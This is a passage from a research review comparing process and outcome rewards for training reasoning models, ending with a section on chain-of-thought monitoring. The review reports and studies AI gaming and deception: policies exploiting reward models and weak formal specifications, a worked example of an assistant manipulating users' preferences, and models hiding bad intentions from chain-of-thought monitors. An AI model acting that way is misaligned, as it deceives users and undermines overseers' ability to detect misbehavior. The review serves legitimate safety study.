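The judge reads a problem and a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the whole solution is right. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward, but GRPO applies the advantage computed from it to every token, including the reasoning and the step labels. If careful checking of the steps leads to better predictions, training makes careful checking more likely.

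The table compares judges built from the same four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training of the judge | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8 |
| Implicit PRM, outcome labels on 197,000 solutions | 41.5 |
| Confidence-based step labels, outcome labels on 197,000 solutions | 45.3 |
| Monte Carlo labels with noise reduction | 61.7 |
| TIPS, outcome labels on 3,200 solutions | 77.7 |

With a longer-reasoning version of the model, TIPS raised the F1 from 60.3 to 85.2, higher than any trained PRM in the comparison but below o1-mini's 87.9. When Fan and colleagues had the shorter-reasoning model output only labels, without written reasoning, its F1 started at 47.5 and rose 0.7 points. The written reasoning accounts for most of the difference between TIPS and earlier outcome-trained scorers.

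They also offer a theoretical explanation:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the judge's reasoning $Z$ gives about the true step labels $Y$. $R$ is the judge's internal representation before it starts writing, and $D$ is whether the solution is correct. The three terms on the right are the uncertainty about the outcome before the reasoning, the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate $P_e$, and the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew all the step labels.

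If half the solutions are right and the judge can't predict which ones better than chance before it writes its reasoning, the first term is 1 bit. An error rate of 10% subtracts 0.47 bits, and if the step labels almost determine the outcome, the last term might subtract another 0.1. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

This result is weaker than it may seem, because the bound can never exceed one bit, the most information that "right or wrong" can carry. Finding the first error in a ten-step solution can take up to 3.5 bits, because there are eleven possible answers, including "no error". A judge that could detect only that a solution contained an error, without locating it, could satisfy the theorem. The evidence that TIPS teaches a judge where the error is comes from the experiments.

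In one experiment, an older seven-billion-parameter Qwen model used as the judge rapidly improved at predicting the outcome, but its F1 for finding errors peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that this model learned a shortcut for recognizing wrong solutions without checking them properly. A model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both tasks.

The gains were also smaller on agent tasks, where an attempt may fail because the agent omitted a necessary action rather than took a wrong step. On AgentProcessBench, first-error accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 points for three models, to between 45% and 49%. An eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell 3.2 points on one of the four task sets.

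TIPS raised the reasoning judge's F1 by 25 points, but this barely improved its choice of answers. The trained judge chose the right answer from eight solutions 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the untrained judge and 67.8% for majority voting. Outcome labels also do little to teach a judge to catch a faulty step in a solution with the right answer. Fan and colleagues did not use their judge as a reward for training a policy, so TIPS shows that outcome labels can produce a good step judge but does not show whether such a judge improves training.

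### Step checks in a half-billion-parameter model

*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, a July 2026 paper, found a large advantage for step rewards when training a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with GRPO. A program compared each step with the calculations in a reference solution. The step reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference.

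| Weight of steps | Weight of final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The model trained with step rewards solved 132 more of the 1,319 test problems than the one trained with outcome rewards, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences between training runs are harder to rule out, because the team ran each version only once. The paper attributes the dip at a step weight of 0.1 to a conflict between the two rewards, but it could also be ordinary variation between runs.

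The experiment used no learned step scorer, so it didn't test a PRM. The step reward also used more information than the outcome reward, since it needs a worked solution to every problem rather than just the answer. The last calculation in a grade-school problem usually produces that answer, so the step reward partly includes the outcome.

It is also unclear why the step reward helped. According to the abstract, it led to sounder reasoning and more suitable solution lengths, but on a sample of 45 questions the model trained only with the step reward did worst at both. Only 64% of its steps matched the reference calculations, compared with 77% for the outcome-trained model, even though it was rewarded for matching them.

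The advantage mostly disappears with larger policies. The PRM and answer checking nearly tied in both DeepMind's single-solution results and PURE's seven-billion-parameter runs. These experiments differ too much to establish a trend with size, but they are reason not to assume that the ten-point gap holds for large models.

### Why developers may have preferred outcomes

The simplest explanation is that answers in mathematics and code are easy to check. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits part of GRPO's success to its use on tasks with verifiable rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that answer checking lets developers score large numbers of solutions without a person reading each one. This explains well why learned outcome models lost their place in mathematical training, since they only predict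 what a program can check directly. It explains the absence of step scores less well, because Monte Carlo labels also need a checkable answer, and checking the answer does not show which step went wrong.

Resistance to reward hacking explains more, but it is mainly a reason not to train on a PRM alone. In small experiments, step scores were much harder to hack when an answer check limited them. Developers also accept some risk of hacking when they see a benefit, as Zhipu does with its ORMs.

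Stronger base models need less help with individual steps because they more often reach a right answer for GRPO to reinforce. But developers choose harder problems as models get stronger. For GLM-5, Zhipu selected mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but a stronger model could. Groups of sampled answers with no right answer therefore remain a problem at scale, and a PRM could help most with these groups.

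Zhipu samples 32 solutions to each problem in its reasoning training. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, 81% of these groups will contain at least one correct solution, compared with 56% for groups of 16. This raises the question of whether extra samples are a better use of computation than step scores.

Whether the computation spent on step rewards would be better spent on more samples depends heavily on how the step scores are made. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 samples has a 15% chance of containing a right answer. In the 2026 study of dense rewards and GRPO, Monte Carlo completions took up 91% of the generated tokens. Using those tokens for ordinary samples instead would allow about 176 solutions per problem and raise the chance of a right answer to 83%. A learned PRM only scores existing solutions, and in the experiments that rewarded sound prefixes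 it made updates about a tenth slower. Using that extra time for sampling would add one or two solutions per group and raise the chance from 15% to about 16%. Computation is a strong argument against Monte Carlo rewards but a weak one against a trained PRM, unless the PRM is much larger or the engineering effort is the real obstacle.

None of the four explanations is enough on its own. Checkable answers made outcome training possible and hard to exploit, and capable base models made it productive. Once outcome training worked, a PRM had to improve on a simple system that was already getting better quickly.

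### Whether PRMs had a fair test

The case that outcome rewards didn't win at scale begins with DeepSeek's failed attempt to use a process reward model (PRM), which the company barely documented. The attempt may well have come before the methods that later made step rewards safer. Gao and colleagues published Clip and Delta in October 2024, and Qwen described consensus filtering the same month that DeepSeek released R1. Training on the minimum step score and using a PRM only for failed groups came later still.

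Large-scale tests of the better methods are missing too. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter experiment predates them and had few step labels. The newer comparisons, from Clip and Delta to progress rewards, used policies with at most nine billion parameters. At that size, progress rewards gained more than seven points over outcome rewards. The lack of later large-scale trials may be due to habit and existing investment as much as evidence, since companies built their training systems around checking outcomes. Moonshot, for instance, created about 51 million isolated software environments while training and evaluating Kimi K3, according to 许.

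The main reply is that DeepSeek and Qwen, the companies best placed to make PRMs work, had every reason to try, yet DeepSeek-R1 and, by Feng and colleagues' account, QwQ-32B were trained without them. MiniMax used step-level rewards, but the ones it describes concern format, language and structure. If PRMs offered a large and easy gain in reasoning, at least one developer would probably have reported it.

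The known gains from process rewards also support the reply, since most were small and some shrank with stronger policies or longer training. The main exception is progress rewards, which measure the chance of success rather than whether a step is correct.

The reply is convincing for competition mathematics with short, checkable answers, where a PRM probably would not have helped much. It is weaker for problems that a policy almost never solves and for agents that take thousands of actions, because a single reward at the end carries little information. A fair test would train the same large policy for thousands of updates, once with a well-filtered PRM constrained by an answer check and once with the PRM's compute used for extra samples.

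## Grading reasoning when the final answer is not enough

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. The problem already states the conclusion, so there is no final answer to match, and only the argument can be right or wrong. In other tasks, the result comes late or is missing. An agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and a biologist who checks a laboratory procedure before running it has no result to look at. Even a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. On the hardest problems it checked, Qwen found faulty steps behind more than two-fifths of its policy's correct answers.

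### DeepSeek's proof verifier

In November 2025, ten months after the R1 paper, DeepSeek published a model trained with rewards from a learned judge of reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. Zhihong Shao had earlier worked on *Math-Shepherd* and *DeepSeekMath*.

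The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis of any flaws and ends with a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or gap. It scores the quality of the whole argument rather than each step, so it is closer to an ORM than to a PRM in the usual sense.

For training data, the team collected 17,503 proof problems from contests on the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample. The team then trained the verifier with reinforcement learning. If the mathematicians' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward is $1-|s'-s|$, provided the response follows the required format.

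A verifier can earn this reward in full by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if the flaw it reports does not exist. To fix this, the team had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses on whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. It trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted grade. The average grade the meta-verifier gave the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier had also supplied part of the training reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, whether or not they are more accurate.

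### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The verifier's score then served as the reward for a proof generator. Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to write and grade a proof in one response tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found errors. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof followed by its own analysis and score $s'$, and receives

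$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\, m$$

Here $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, and $m$ is the meta-verification grade for the self-analysis. A badly formatted response gets zero. With a perfect self-analysis ($m = 1$), the formula gives these rewards:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
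| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for reporting that its proof is flawed than for presenting the flawed proof as correct, but it never gains by writing a bad proof just to report the flaws. Its reward is highest when it finds and fixes flaws before answering.

The team trained both models with GRPO on one reward per response, so the method doesn't help with credit assignment.

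### Labels from repeated checking

As the generator improves, its remaining errors get harder to spot, and the verifier needs new training data to keep up. The team first had people label the new proofs with the help of several verifier analyses, then automated the labeling. For each proof, the verifier writes $n$ independent analyses. If an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses it several times, and the analysis is confirmed if most assessments agree with it. If at least $k$ of the analyses that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw is confirmed, the proof gets 1. Otherwise, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

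Suppose five of eight analyses give a proof a score of 1, two give it 0.5 and one gives it 0. With $k = 1$, a single confirmed fatal flaw overrides the five approvals, as it should for a proof. If the meta-verifier rejects the fatal flaw but confirms a minor one, the proof gets no automatic label.

Running more analyses helps when the verifier detects a flaw only some of the time. If each analysis has a 20% chance of catching it, eight independent analyses will all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 will all miss it less than once in a million. More analyses don't help with errors the verifier never detects. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic process replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks agreed well with experts, but they give no agreement rate.

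### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the team used the generator in a large search that began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In each round, the team selected the 64 best proofs and eight analyses of each, favoring analyses that reported flaws. The generator then wrote a revised proof for each pairing of a proof with one of its analyses. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

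Mathematicians then graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. The human contestants had no comparable search available, so the scores are a better comparison of results than of ability.

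The expert grades come from outside the training loop, so a generator that had only learned to fool its verifier would not have earned them. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of the team's own problems is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's verifier did the grading. None of the results isolates the effect of the learned reward, since the paper has no matching run trained without it.

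DeepSeekMath-V2 returns to training a policy on a learned judge of its reasoning. It drops step boundaries, step labels and step-level credit, which avoids the R1 paper's objection that steps are hard to define. Written critiques and meta-verification address the paper's objection that intermediate reasoning is hard to judge. The team regularly retrained the verifier to counter reward hacking, although DeepSeek had earlier criticized PRMs for the resources that retraining requires.

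### Step verifiers that reason before judging

Other groups kept the step scores but changed how the scorer produces them. A classifier PRM outputs only numbers, while a generative PRM first writes a critique of the step. Its score is the probability it then assigns to a verdict such as "yes" or "correct". *A Survey of Process Reward Models* calls these two stages "think" and "judge".

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, have the model analyze each step in words, write a short Python program to test it, and run the program before giving a verdict. To label a step for training, they divide the completion success rate after the step by the rate before it and accept the step if the ratio is at least 0.8. A step that lowers the rate from 0.5 to 0.25 has a ratio of 0.5 and counts as wrong, whereas an ordinary hard label would accept it. Consensus filtering with a language-model judge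 then removed about half of the solutions. All 23,000 training examples come from MATH problems.

| Scorer | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdicts only, 7B | 23,000 | 60.0 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | about 344,000 | 73.5 |
| GenPRM, 7B, one critique per step | 23,000 | 75.2 |
| GenPRM, 7B, eight critiques per step | 23,000 | 80.5 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | about 344,000 | 78.3 |
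| GenPRM, 32B, one critique per step | 23,000 | 77.6 |
| GenPRM, 32B, eight critiques per step | 23,000 | 82.6 |

Written reasoning makes a large difference. The model in the first row, trained on the same labels without it, scored 15 points lower than the 7B GenPRM. Most of the benefit comes from the written analysis, not the code. With eight critiques per step, a version trained and run without code scored 78.8, 1.7 points below the full method.

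However, the critiques used for training came from QwQ-32B, which scores 83.7 as a judge without special training. Training GenPRM therefore partly transfers a better judge's skill to a smaller model. The 7B version started from an R1-distilled model that scored 53.0 as a judge in Feng and colleagues' tests, so it gained a lot. The 32B version started from one that scored 76.7 and gained about one point with a single critique.

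Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed even fewer labels in *Process Reward Models That Think*. They had QwQ-32B-Preview critique solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. These critiques contain about 8,000 step labels, compared with 712,000 for the classifier they trained on all of PRM800K. ThinkPRM, the model trained on the critiques, beat the classifier by up to eight points on ProcessBench.

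Part of the gain came from fixing the output format. Before training, the 14B judge gave no usable verdict on 13% of the OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench, often because it looped or tried to solve the problem itself. Training cut this to 2%. On the same solutions, its F1 for judging whether they were correct rose from 72.8 to 87.3. Judging correctness is easier than finding the first error, so this score isn't comparable with GenPRM's.

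Step labels remained useful for filtering training data. Khalifa and colleagues also trained a model on 128,000 critiques selected only for reaching the right verdict on the whole solution. It guided search much worse than a model trained on 65,000 critiques selected by step labels. Fan and colleagues later trained a strong step judge from outcomes alone, but they used reinforcement learning, so the need for step labels may depend on the training method.

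The main drawback is the computation needed to generate critiques. ThinkPRM's critiques typically run to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and its critique has 3,000, checking 16 solutions takes as many tokens as writing 48 more. Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting over extra solutions worked better on a small token budget, while GenPRM worked better on a large one. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, consider the computation a serious limit on the practical use of such PRMs. It would be an even greater limit in reinforcement learning, where the PRM has to score many solutions to every problem. These experiments did not use GenPRM or ThinkPRM as a training reward.

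Written critiques can also misjudge solutions that backtrack. Once ThinkPRM marks a step wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong too, even though one of them may correct the error.

Generative verifiers can also help label data. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains PRMs without reference answers by using more computation for verification, much as DeepSeek did for whole proofs.

### What counts as a good action

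The label "correct" often doesn't suit an agent's individual steps. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and undoes the mistake with the back button. In another, an agent has to leave the page where it is supposed to post a comment in order to log in. This step is necessary, though it looks like a move away from the goal.

They judge an action by both its value, which they call promise, and its progress. If $M_t$ is the model's prediction after action $t$ and $\hat{Q}_t$ is the training target, the loss for that action is

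$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t-\hat{Q}_t\big)^2 + \beta\,\big[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat{Q}_t-\hat{Q}_{t-1})\big]^2$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of progress. A perfect estimate of promise would already give the right progress, so the second term only matters because estimates are imperfect. Suppose the true chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Predictions of 0.5 and 0.5 are each off by 0.1, and so are predictions of 0.5 and 0.7, but only the second pair shows that the action helped.

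The targets combine the final result of an attempt with the model's own predictions for later actions, a technique called temporal-difference learning. This takes less computation than generating many fresh completions after each action, but errors in the predictions can carry over into the targets.

The team used the scores to guide beam search with a three-billion-parameter agent on an online shopping task (WebShop) and two games. At each stage, the search kept eight partial attempts and tried eight continuations of each.

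| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Promise and progress | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gain over using promise alone is large on two tasks and tiny on BabyAI. With a half-billion-parameter agent, it was between two and six points on all three tasks. A wider search also showed that the ORM was a poor scorer. On WebShop with the small agent, the ORM's result fell from 19.5 to 8.0 as the search grew from two partial attempts to eight, while AgentPRM's rose from 30.5 to 62.5.

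AgentPRM returns to estimating the value of each step, as guided search and Monte Carlo labeling did, instead of judging whether the step is right or wrong in itself. It still needs an environment that reports success at the end, so it can help with long tasks, but not with tasks whose results nobody can check.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that training a PRM is least feasible for the agents that most need step scores. Its method derives the advantage of each action by comparing a policy trained with reinforcement learning to the reference policy, much as an implicit PRM compares two language models, and does not require training a scorer. In tests on multi-agent systems, it located the faulty step almost as accurately as a method trained for that purpose.

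### Code and laboratory procedures

Programs usually have tests, but a new problem may come without them. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one 72-billion-parameter PRM on mathematics and another on code, then used each to choose among programs sampled from three models on four coding benchmarks. The mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark, tied in two and did worse in two. It beat majority voting in eleven.

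This suggests that some of what a PRM learns carries over between subjects. Code data may still be useful, because language models labeled the code solutions and those labels may have been worse. Khalifa and colleagues found less transfer with Qwen's 7B PRM, which struggled to choose programs on LiveCodeBench. The difference in size may explain part of the disagreement.

Laboratory procedures are harder to grade because no program can run the experiment. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to find errors in biological protocols before anyone carries them out. They treated published protocols as correct and had language models introduce errors. An error could be an unsuitable operation, material or condition, or a step that relied on something earlier steps hadn't prepared.

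The model scores each step using its internal state at that step and at the end of the protocol, so unlike an ordinary PRM, it can use later steps to judge earlier ones. In an ablation, using the whole protocol raised the F1 for faulty steps by 3.2 points. An early error doesn't automatically make later steps count as wrong, unlike in DeepMind's labels for mathematics.

On 2,649 test protocols, BioPRM caught 70% of the faulty steps, and 85% of the steps it flagged were faulty. Its F1 was 76.9, compared with 57.7 for the best general language model the team prompted. When the task was to decide whether a whole protocol contained an error, BioPRM's F1 was 84.1 and an ORM's was 80.2. Step supervision thus improved the overall verdict only modestly, but it also let the model locate errors.

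BioPRM's lead over prompted models would probably be smaller in a laboratory, because it was trained on the same kind of artificial errors used in the test, and the test protocols averaged fewer than five steps. It also caught only 49% of the steps that relied on something missing, and detecting those errors depends most on following the whole procedure. The project brings back the classifier PRM almost unchanged, with explicit labels for each step, but uses it to support expert review rather than to train a policy.

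### Exact checks from formal proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle removes the need for a learned judge if someone writes the proof in its formal language. The software checks that every inference follows from the rules and reports an error where one doesn't. If the whole proof compiles, it is correct.

Kamoi and colleagues explain step checking with a small example in logic. The task is to prove C, given that A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. A model's first step derives B from A and "A implies B". Its second step derives C from B and "A implies B". The conclusion is true, so an answer check would accept the solution, but the second step uses the wrong premise. To test a step, a solver looks for a case in which the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. It finds none for the first step, but the second is invalid because C can be false when B and "A implies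 B" are both true.

The team used such checks to train PRMs. Two small language models wrote formal solutions, and the logic solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle labeled 40,000 steps, half as correct and half as incorrect. The trained PRMs then scored mathematical solutions written in ordinary prose. On ProcessBench, the chance that a correct step outscored an incorrect one rose from 67% to 77% for a PRM built on Llama and from 76% to 86% for one built on Qwen. When the PRMs were used to choose among seven solutions to each mathematics problem, accuracy rose by less than two percentage points on average. The gap between finding errors and selecting answers therefore also appears when the labels are exact.

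Exact labels can also train a PRM to judge informal work too strictly. In one solution, the policy rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step that didn't affect the answer. The untrained Llama model scored the step 1.00, and the formally trained PRM scored it 0.68.

*Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) had earlier applied the first-error rule to translating ordinary mathematics into formal Lean statements. It used the point where compilation first failed to label steps for a verifier. More recent systems skip the learned verifier and use the proof assistant as the reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes one such system, Goedel-Code-Prover, which breaks a theorem about a program into smaller goals. Its developers trained the eight-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using Lean's results as the reward.

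Formal checking provides the reliable step labels that PRM training had lacked, and it makes the PRM unnecessary when the proof assistant supplies the reward directly. But the proof assistant checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses what people meant. According to the 2026 paper, a model can exploit this by writing a weak or empty specification. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Lean will accept the proof.

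## The safety argument for supervising reasoning

The DeepMind and OpenAI teams that collected the first human step labels cared about safety as well as accuracy. Both argued that supervising a model's reasoning would help keep more capable AI systems safe. Since 2025, several safety researchers, including some from those teams, have warned that rewarding the reasoning could make it less useful for catching misbehavior.

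### From measured results to endorsed steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun laid out the argument in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organization that worked on AI for literature reviews. A later post, *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, traces the idea mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano.

The argument starts from the difficulty of measuring what people want. Nobody can turn a goal such as "cause no side effects that people would dislike if they understood them" into a reward, so developers train on a measurable substitute. For an AI that advises a business, that substitute might be the returns on its decisions. Training then rewards anything that raises the measured returns. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect a capable enough system to tamper with the measurement if that is easier than making good decisions.

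They would instead reward decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, and give the supervisor AI tools for examining them. The reward would not depend on the returns, so this would also allow training on tasks whose results arrive too late to be useful, such as forecasting a policy's effects over several decades.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate the incentive with an assistant that talks to the same user many times. If the reward is the user's total satisfaction, the assistant can gain by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Suppose a manipulative reply gets a rating of 0.4 but raises each of the next two ratings from 0.5 to 0.9, while an honest reply gets 0.6 and doesn't affect the later ratings. The three ratings total 2.2 with the manipulative reply and 1.6 with the honest one. If each reply earns only its own rating, the honest reply gets the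 higher reward, so training no longer encourages manipulation, although it is still possible.

According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, the idea is now also called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA. Training uses only the immediate rating, but the person giving it can consider long-term effects.

Many PRM methods lack this protection, which DeepMind's PRM training had because it treated each step as a separate episode. In GRPO with process rewards, a step's advantage includes the scores of all later steps, so a phrase that inflated those scores would be rewarded for each of them. Monte Carlo labels make the reward depend directly on outcomes, because they score a step by how often continuations from it reach the correct answer.

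Rewarding steps that people endorse should also keep reasoning understandable, because it favors steps they can follow. But supervisors need some understanding of the task to judge those steps. Developers can train a chip-design system on power consumption and chip area without knowing how to lay out a chip, but judging its individual decisions takes an expert. Lightman and colleagues are more confident about the benefits, calling process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards an aligned chain of thought directly instead of using outcomes as a proxy for aligned behavior.

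### The negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by choosing a safer method. Developers are under pressure to deploy the most capable model, so a high tax makes them less likely to use the method. Lightman and colleagues reported that process supervision had a negative tax, because their PRM chose right answers more often than their ORM did. They hoped this would lead developers to adopt process supervision for its performance and get the safety benefits as well. In its announcement, OpenAI qualified the claim with "at least in the math domain" and wrote that process supervision might offer "the best of both worlds" if the results generalized.

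The experiment supports only part of this claim. It compared how accurately two scorers chose answers. It didn't compare policies trained in each way, so it didn't measure the alignment tax on training. It also didn't test whether the process-supervised system was safer, which was inferred from the argument. In DeepMind's comparison, policies trained on the two kinds of learned score performed almost equally well, which implies a tax close to zero.

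The technical reports on large reasoning models do not show the hoped-for adoption of learned scores for step correctness. Pressure to improve performance was expected to lead developers to adopt process supervision, but it led them to favor answer checking instead.

Ought recognized this risk in 2022. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that training a whole system on a single metric can almost always improve that metric, and that such systems had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. They thought impressive results from process-based feedback might change the field's habits.

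### Endorsed text and actual reasoning

A PRM only predicts people's ratings, so its scores are a proxy, just as outcome rewards are, and policies have learned to exploit them. Policies can therefore still exploit their reward when a PRM replaces outcome rewards.

The human labels behind the scorer have limits too. OpenAI showed its labelers the correct final answer to each problem, partly to help them notice their own misunderstandings. Labelers would not have this help on tasks where nobody knows the answer, which are among the tasks for which Stuhlmüller and Byun most wanted process supervision.

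They also had in mind a different kind of system, made of many components, each with a role that people understand and can check separately. A PRM usually scores text from one large neural network, whose internal workings remain opaque. Uesato and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent what happens inside the network, especially where a model might deceive people. A policy could reach an answer one way and write down different steps that people would endorse.

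The design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, gives a reason to expect the written steps to matter on long problems. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains, a Transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the tokens that the model writes. A calculation with too many consecutive stages for one pass through the layers must therefore use the text as working memory.

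Models learn from human writing, so people can usually understand their reasoning text, but it may leave out relevant information. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expresses little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text is complete and accurate, but it expects sophisticated sequential reasoning to appear in that text. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its performance didn't suffer, so the model did not depend on information hidden in the exact wording.

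A PRM probably scores much of the model's actual reasoning in a long derivation, but the written steps may have less to do with what the model does when the problem is easy or a motive takes little reasoning to work out.

Mathematics is also a weak test of the safety argument, since Uesato and colleagues expected good outcomes and good reasoning to coincide more there than elsewhere. If a policy learns sound algebra from answer checking, that is little evidence that answer checking is safe for tasks where bad behavior improves the measured result. Process supervision might still be useful for those tasks, even though its accuracy in mathematics was similar to that of outcome supervision.

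### The case for leaving the chain of thought unrewarded

The paper by Korbak and colleagues has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations. They include Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the DeepMind study of step labels, and Bowen Baker, who worked on OpenAI's. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who also worked on the OpenAI study, endorsed the paper.

One argument for rewarding only results is that a model has no direct incentive to make its chain of thought look good if the reward ignores it. When the model plans to cheat, it may write "Let's hack", and an automated monitor that reads the reasoning can flag it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that training favors whatever reasoning helps the model get a high reward, so the chain of thought should contain thinking that affects the result.

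Informative reasoning partly answers an objection from Uesato and colleagues, who argued that developers can't make outcome rewards safe just by penalizing tampering, because that works only for tampering they can detect. It lets developers detect more tampering, and they can then repair the reward or the training task without supervising the reasoning. Anthropic describes this as its response to reward hacks found during training. Korbak and colleagues caution that even such repairs, repeated over many training runs, might favor models whose reasoning reveals less.

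OpenAI reports in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that penalizing a model for expressing bad intentions can teach it to hide them and still misbehave, and gives this as a reason for putting no direct training pressure on either model's chain of thought. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi turned the idea into a rule that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehavior.

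*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitors that read the chain of thought, with two exceptions for Claude Mythos Preview. Filters with access to the reasoning screened some of the fine-tuning data, and a technical error let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected the model.

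Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that exposing the chain of thought to the reward signal makes a model's reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of its intentions. It suggests testing for leaks by changing only the chain of thought in a sample of attempts and checking whether the reward changes. Webull, a financial news feed, reports that Anthropic later estimated that leakage also affected at least 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, and that it aimed to bring the rate below 0.1%.

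Some evidence suggests that outcome training can leave reasoning informative. OpenAI tested its models in 24 environments, and in almost all of them, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The reasoning did not become materially harder to monitor over two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

Leaving reasoning unrewarded may also have a downside, though OpenAI's measured example concerns the choice of model. A smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". The tax is positive, unlike the one Lightman and colleagues reported.

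The policy also does not guarantee that reasoning stays easy to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls preserving the ability to monitor reasoning a "core goal" but reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The overview does not give a cause, so we can't tell from this decline how much the choice of reward matters.

Two papers from October 2026 propose training models to reason informatively instead of hoping that informative reasoning survives. *Monitorability Is Trainable* defines a training objective for this. *Learning to Be Monitored* focuses on whether the reasoning reveals that a particular change to the input influenced the response. Both return to rewarding the chain of thought, but for disclosure instead of correctness. Disclosure also has to be rewarded through a proxy, and *Learning to Be Monitored* warns that rewarding a general statistical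 link between reasoning and output can encourage the model to include information irrelevant to what the monitor is looking for.

### How far the objection reaches PRMs

Korbak and colleagues list rewards for valid reasoning steps among the kinds of training that might make reasoning less informative, along with rewards for brevity, style or the absence of offensive content. A policy can't game all of these rewards in the same way.

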